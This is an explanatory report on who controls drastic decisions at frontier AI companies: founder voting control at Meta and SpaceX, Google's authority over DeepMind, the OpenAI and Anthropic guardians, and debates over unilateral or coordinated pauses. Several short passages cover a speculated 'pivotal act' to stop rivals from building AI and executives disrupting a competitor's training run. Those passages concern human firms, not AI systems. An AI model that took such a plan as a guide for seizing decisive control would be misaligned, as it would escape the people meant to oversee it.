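Meta's outside stockholders can propose changes but cannot force them through. A 2026 proposal asked the board to move to one vote per share and suggested phasing out the extra votes within seven years, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* reports that the proposal received 26.5% of the vote at the May annual meeting. A separate request to publish results by class of stock received 20.1%.

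If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against both proposals, most of the votes cast by other shareholders supported them. In that case, those shareholders cast at most 39% of the votes, of which at least 68% favoured equal voting and at least 52% favoured publishing the results by class. Even unanimous support from them would not have passed either proposal, and both were only requests to the board.

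Meta's directors could try to stop a drastic decision by refusing to approve it or by dismissing Zuckerberg as chief executive. Under the usual rules, he could then use his voting majority to replace them. He would probably need slightly longer than Musk, whose position as chief executive is written into SpaceX's charter, but the outcome would be the same.

The courts have been a more effective check. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares that would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his stock and keep control. Stockholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, days before a trial at which he was due to testify. Stockholders could claim a breach of the duty of loyalty because the plan served Zuckerberg's personal interest in keeping his votes. A decision to withhold an AI model for safety reasons would be much harder to challenge in court.

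### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. The two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, according to 9to5Google's summary of a report in *1843*, The Economist's sister magazine. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The board's membership was secret, but DeepMind's three founders were rumoured to be on it.

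On paper, this was a power that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guardians have. However, the account of the agreement's legal force came from one unnamed person, and it is unclear who could enforce the contract. If only DeepMind could sue, Google would control both sides of the dispute, much as Unilever did at Ben & Jerry's.

DeepMind's founders also wanted a more independent legal structure. During years of talks with Google, they proposed ideas including a structure like a nonprofit's, because they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement.

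The Verge reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would instead oversee DeepMind's future work. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that DeepMind had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy" and the full support of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Such a council can stop a dangerous project, but its members work for the company that would profit from it.

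DeepMind has since become more closely tied to Google. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis.

### Who can overrule Google DeepMind's leaders

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, can cancel an experiment or argue against a release, but he can't sustain a long pause without his superiors' support. Google pays the staff, provides the computing power and sells the products. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could reverse a pause, move the work to another team or replace Hassabis. Alphabet's board could overrule Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held enough votes between them to replace that board.

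The same chain of command would prevent Hassabis from merging the lab with a competitor or giving its research away, since Google owns both. His main influence is informal. If he and his leading researchers threatened to resign, Google would have to take them seriously, as OpenAI's board had to when its staff threatened to leave in 2023.

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, discusses Google's agreement to let the US Department of War use its models, including for autonomous weapons. It argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen. If so, the condition did not bind Google in practice. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned, says he tried and failed to prevent the agreement, but the episode doesn't show that Hassabis opposed it and was overruled.

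A wealthy parent company can also make restraint easier. Google DeepMind doesn't have to raise money from outside investors, so Alphabet could pay for a pause that would bankrupt a start-up, but only if Alphabet's leaders chose to.

### Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence

After playing central roles in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab and Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Private companies do not have to publish their investor agreements, so there is little evidence about who controls them.

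News reports in 2025 described an unusual arrangement in which Murati's vote on the board counted for one more than the votes of all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes against their four. The founding team's shares reportedly carried 100 times the normal number of votes, and Murati could cast them on the team's behalf. If these terms still apply, no director or investor can outvote her, though investors can refuse to provide more money.

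Safe Superintelligence's founders announced in 2024 that their business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to release no product until they had built a safe superintelligence. That plan removes the pressure to launch products, but it does not cover how voting power is divided between the founders and investors.

| Developer | Who can approve a drastic decision | Who inside the company can stop it |
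|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI division | Musk, replacing directors if necessary | Nobody |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, replacing directors if necessary | The board, but only until he replaces it |
| Google DeepMind | Google's executives and Alphabet's board | The same people, or Page and Brin through their votes |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati, if the 2025 reports still hold | Nobody on the board, on the same condition |
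| Safe Superintelligence | Its board, under the default rules | Depends on its private agreements |

### The case for founder control

A founder with a majority of the votes can accept years of losses without fear of being fired. Activist investors can't threaten to replace the board, and a hostile buyer can't take over even when the share price is low. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while many investors objected. He could also fund a safety project over their objections if he believed in it.

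Stock market returns give this argument some support. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies that have listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes. The benefits may also be temporary. Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), a statement by a British pension investor on its vote at Meta, cites research finding that any early advantages fade rapidly.

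Founders may also find it easier to get their decisions carried out. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but most of the staff sided with him. Employees who joined a company because of its founder might accept a pause ordered by the founder but resist one ordered by a trustee they had never met.

### The case against it

Protection from investors helps a founder who wants to race as much as one who wants to be cautious. If Musk or Zuckerberg underestimated a danger, nobody else at the company could order more caution. The mission guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic may fail to act, but they give someone other than the chief executive a chance to impose a pause. Anthropic's founders also share their controlling vote among seven people and do not choose most of the board.

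Large investors object that founder control leaves them bearing the risks with no remedy. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII 2026) warned SpaceX that buyers of its Class A shares would have little or no voice even as their economic stake grew. In May, California's largest public pension fund and the comptrollers of New York State and New York City complained that Musk was chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman while also leading several other companies. A founder with so many roles may not have time to examine a dangerous decision properly, and directors he can dismiss at will have little reason to insist that he does.

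These investors care mainly about returns, so they might have opposed a costly pause as strongly as they opposed Musk's extra votes. Giving outside stockholders more power would make a founder's mistakes easier to correct, but it could also make AI companies less willing to give up profit for safety.

SpaceX's Class B shares normally lose their extra votes when the owner sells them, but Musk can transfer his to relatives and certain trusts with those votes intact. Investors who trust Musk's judgment about AI could therefore end up relying on an heir's judgment instead.

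A founder who controls the company can also easily reverse a promise. When Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown in September 2026, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Hassabis would have needed Google's agreement to slow his lab down, while Musk could have ordered SpaceX to slow down and cancelled the order the next day without asking anyone.

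## One decision against competitors, tested in each company

Musk can make a drastic decision alone at SpaceX, but more people would have a say at OpenAI or Anthropic. The table compares formal powers over three of the test decisions: holding back the company's own AI (A), merging with or assisting a rival (B), and putting lawful pressure on rivals (C). SpaceX represents founder-controlled companies.

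| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Executives, any director, or the Foundation's safety committee | Executives or any director; the Trust can advise | Musk or any director |
| Approve A, C, or help short of a merger | The company's board; the safety committee can also halt a release itself | The board, where the Trust chooses four of seven directors | The board, most of which Musk can replace in a day |
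| Approve a merger | The board, the stockholders and the Foundation | The board, and a stockholder vote that the founders control | The board, and a stockholder vote that Musk controls |
| Block | The Foundation for mergers; the safety committee on safety and security | The founders for mergers; otherwise only the board | Musk |
| Reverse | The board, or new directors whom the Foundation chooses | The board, or new directors whom the Trust and the founders choose | Musk, through the board |
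| Sue the directors | Stockholders, with 2% of shares for claims about balancing; two attorneys general over OpenAI's commitments | Stockholders, with $2 million of shares for claims about balancing | Stockholders with 3% of shares, who must prove fraud or similar misconduct |

A rival harmed by decision C may also have a claim against any of the three companies. Decision D, unlawful interference with a rival, remains unlawful even if a board, guardian or founder approves it.

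### Holding back a model, from proposal to reversal

A chief executive who favours a pause can start one within hours. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's procedure is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such questions to the board.

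On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it, and to improve its alignment with human intentions. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Lotz mentions no vote by the board or the Trust.

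If the chief executive opposes a pause, the directors have to meet and vote, which could take hours or a few days. At OpenAI, five of the nine directors could order a pause, but dismissing Altman for resisting it would take six of the eight nonemployee directors. A narrow majority might therefore order a pause and still depend on him to carry it out. The Foundation's safety committee could halt a release without the board, though its power over training is uncertain.

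At Anthropic, the Trust's three current directors need a fourth vote. The trustees could add one by filling the empty seat, but this might take weeks if the nominating committee objected and employees had to vote. At SpaceX, most of the directors who tried to impose a pause on Musk could lose their seats the same day.

Employees would probably react within days, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Over the following weeks, Anthropic would keep paying for computing power it was not fully using. Its committed payments for the year from September 2026 average about $8 billion every six weeks. Its share price might fall, but its public stockholders could not replace the board. A few slow weeks would have little effect on whether it met Google's twelve-month revenue targets.

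Lawsuits take months or years, so a stockholder who wanted training to resume would need an early court order, and the business judgment rule makes one unlikely.

Financial pressure also takes a long time to become decisive. The earlier example of a two-year pause at Anthropic left out the company's savings, which Mowshowitz put at $131 billion in October. Those savings would cover a shortfall of $80 billion a year for about 20 months, but the shortfall would probably grow, because he estimates Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

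The directors could end the pause in a single meeting. If they refused, OpenAI's investors could remove only a minority of them in a year, and Anthropic's investors could remove none without the founders. Investors would do better to put pressure on the executives, the guardians or the company's finances.

### Helping a rival or putting pressure on one

A merger (decision B) takes months at all three companies. The directors can agree on terms within weeks, but stockholders must then vote, and federal law makes the companies wait, initially for 30 days, while antitrust regulators review a large deal. If control of OpenAI would change, the Foundation must also consent and give California at least 21 days' notice first. The rival's board must also agree, which no guardian or founder can arrange.

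Helping a rival by contract is faster and harder to undo. OpenAI's board could license its best model to a competitor within days, and Anthropic's board could do the same after notifying the Trust. If the competitor received the model's weights, new directors appointed a week later could cancel the contract, but the competitor would keep what it had learned.

How quickly a company can carry out decision C depends on the method. It can cut off a rival's access to its models in hours and restore it just as fast, though it may owe damages. Buying a company takes months. A campaign for binding limits can begin immediately but may take years to produce a law.

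Anthropic is already campaigning for legislation that would bind its rivals as well as itself. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, limit the use of AI to build better AI, and control the pace of the most advanced development. Anthropic's new stockholders had no vote on the proposal, and they would struggle to sue over it, because lobbying is an ordinary business decision.

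### Why guardians might make drastic action easier

Directors elected by investors have to worry about losing their seats if the share price falls. The guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic largely remove that worry. Fortune (2026) quotes Jesse Fried, co-author of the "double trouble" theory, as saying that OpenAI's directors are "not really constrained any more" than they were in 2023. He considers this a danger to investors. The same freedom helps a board that wants to stop a profitable but dangerous project.

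The mission also gives directors a lawful reason to lose money. An ordinary board would usually have to argue that a pause protected the company's long-term value, which is hard to show before anything has gone wrong. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic can instead justify a pause by citing the danger to the public.

Guardians can also replace directors who refuse to act. Suppose four of the nine directors of OpenAI's company want a pause and five do not, so the proposal fails. All nine also sit on the Foundation's board, together with Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. If those two side with the four, the group has six of the Foundation's eleven votes, enough to replace the five opponents if a simple majority decides.

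If only three of the company's directors supported the pause, the same group would have five votes and lose. So unless directors vote differently in their two roles, the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors can save a pause only when it is one vote short of a majority on the company's board. The Foundation could also use this power to end a pause. If five of the company's directors supported it, Kolter and Christiano could join the other four to replace those five.

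Anthropic's trustees are not on the company's board, so they could act even if none of its current directors wanted a pause. They could fill the vacant seat and replace the three directors they have already chosen, though one of the four seats has a special procedure. Neither guardian is publicly known to have replaced directors to obtain a pause.

### Why they might make it harder

Guardians also increase the number of people who have to agree. A founder who becomes convinced of a danger can act the same day. Anthropic's trustees would first have to agree among themselves, then find directors who share their concern, because they cannot tell directors how to vote. Those directors would then have to win a vote.

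So the outcome depends heavily on who the guardians are. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general gives stronger protection than earlier plans did. But she said of the directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

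People who have no vote can force even a united board to give way. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. The lessors expect payment, and employees who own shares may want rapid growth. Altman seems to expect pressure from public investors too. In September he said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

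Staff, suppliers and lenders can thwart founders as well as guardians, so their influence is not much of an argument against guardians. Employees may, however, be more loyal to a founder.

The value of a guardian depends mostly on whether the chief executive recognises the danger. If Altman or Amodei wants to pause, he can start without a guardian's help, and a guardian is unlikely to object. If he doesn't want to, the people who could impose a pause would need nearly every available vote.

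### A power to stop is not a power to attack

OpenAI's safety committee can prevent the release of a model, but neither it nor Anthropic's trustees can order engineers to disrupt a competitor's training run. That order would have to come from the board or executives, who control the staff and computers. A guardian who wanted to attack a rival would need directors willing to approve the plan and employees willing to carry it out. Any of them could refuse, and if the plan was illegal, refusing would protect them from liability.

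Guardians are also poorly placed to stop executives from acting against a rival. An attack on a computer system could be over within hours, while replacing directors takes days or weeks. The Trust's known rights to advance notice cover transfers of shares and of capable models, not action against competitors. OpenAI's safety committee has a stronger right to intervene, but someone would have to alert it in time.

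CA23 (2026) suspects in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic might eventually attempt something like this. CA23 infers from the company's conduct that it intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to make that AI safer, then develop it further and gamble on a "pivotal act". A pivotal act is a single decisive step that changes the course of AI development, usually by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous system.

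Amodei says instead that Anthropic's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and to spread them by competing for staff and customers. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. CA23 only speculates about Anthropic's intentions, but if Anthropic's executives did attempt a pivotal act, the Trust could not choose new directors quickly enough to stop them.

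### If unguarded rivals keep going

A company that pauses bears all the losses, while the public benefits only if the pause makes AI development safer overall. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's view in June 2026 that one company could pause more easily than several, but would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued.

Suppose all AI companies advance at the same speed, and the leader is four weeks ahead of its nearest rival when it pauses for six weeks. The rival catches up after four weeks and then moves ahead, so the pause delays the world's most advanced AI by four weeks and leaves the company that paused two weeks behind. In general, a pause by the leader delays the most advanced AI by the length of the pause or of the lead, whichever is shorter. A pause by the company in second place would not delay it.

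The delay from a single company's pause is therefore likely to be short. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it would most want to pause. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he called six weeks "very substantial". If all US companies paused together, the delay could last only as long as their lead over developers in other countries. Amodei agreed, and warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead.

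The calculation may underestimate the benefits of a pause. If rivals learn from the leader's published research and products, its pause will slow them too. A pause can also make the company's own models safer, even if it delays nobody else's. Better precautions at OpenAI alone could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

The time gained by pausing may also be more useful now than it was a few years ago. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. He believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But a company is unlikely to gain a year by pausing alone. It would have to persuade other companies to slow down, or governments to make them.

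*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests how a company might pause on its own. The company would stop its largest training runs, defining the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment research and products. It would resume training if its pause did not lead others to do the same. This plan would limit its losses, keep its employees in work and preserve the revenue it needs to pay suppliers. However, publicly offering to extend the pause if rivals joined would increase the antitrust risk.

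Irving was responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes campaigns urging AI companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander explains that he would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause, and that his second choice is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If both fail, he wants to keep open the option of those companies racing ahead, using their lead to make their AI safer, and releasing it at the last possible moment.

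The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin objects that this last plan hardly differs in practice from an openly nationalist race for dominance. In both, Buterin (2026) writes in *Contra Scott on SURA*, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate so that they will have more time later. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

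Alexander's plan also assumes that somebody would make the racing company stop in time. At Anthropic, that would probably be its executives or a board majority, and by then the company would have more money and more supplier contracts at stake than it has today. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic could approve his second choice, a pause among safety-minded companies, but the subscribers are challenging that kind of agreement in court.

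Some evidence suggests that one company's example can influence others. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for competitors. OpenAI soon made a similar commitment, and Amodei says that a White House agreement on superintelligence has since recommended such steps for the whole industry. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for admitting them after the Hugging Face incident.

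### What company leaders said about slowing down together

For most of 2026, leaders of the main AI companies said that a serious slowdown had to be collective. In June, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

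The July statement by AI company employees, which the subscribers cite in their lawsuit, gathered more than 1,200 signatures. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate even though all would be better off cooperating. It adds that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown would affect investors far beyond these companies.

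Amodei's September essay won the support of his main competitors within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, a former Trump official, then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show they were only seeking favourable regulation or trying to influence the election.

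OpenAI had already said that it would work with other companies on safety with or without government support. Altman said that pacing meant moving more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, not stopping, and that this would be "well worth" it. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement, but Zuckerberg controls the votes, so he decides what Meta does.

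In his November essay, Amodei went a little further towards acting alone. Besides the six-week delay, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, but did not commit Anthropic to adopting that unilaterally.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. Assuming six more generations of models separate current AI from one that Anthropic can no longer stop, he calculates that waiting 14 days per generation would gain 84 days. The waits Amodei wants for the whole industry would gain 360 to 540 days by the same method. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever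 its competitors do.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related criticism that Anthropic's attempt to lead the field, so that others will copy its safety practices, also encourages them to race. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, but thinks the standards it is spreading are still far too low.

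Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and says the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The charter does not require the board to share his position. Directors who thought the danger was already too great could vote to stop without waiting for Amodei, competitors or Congress. The Trust can appoint such directors, but nothing public suggests that it has looked for them.
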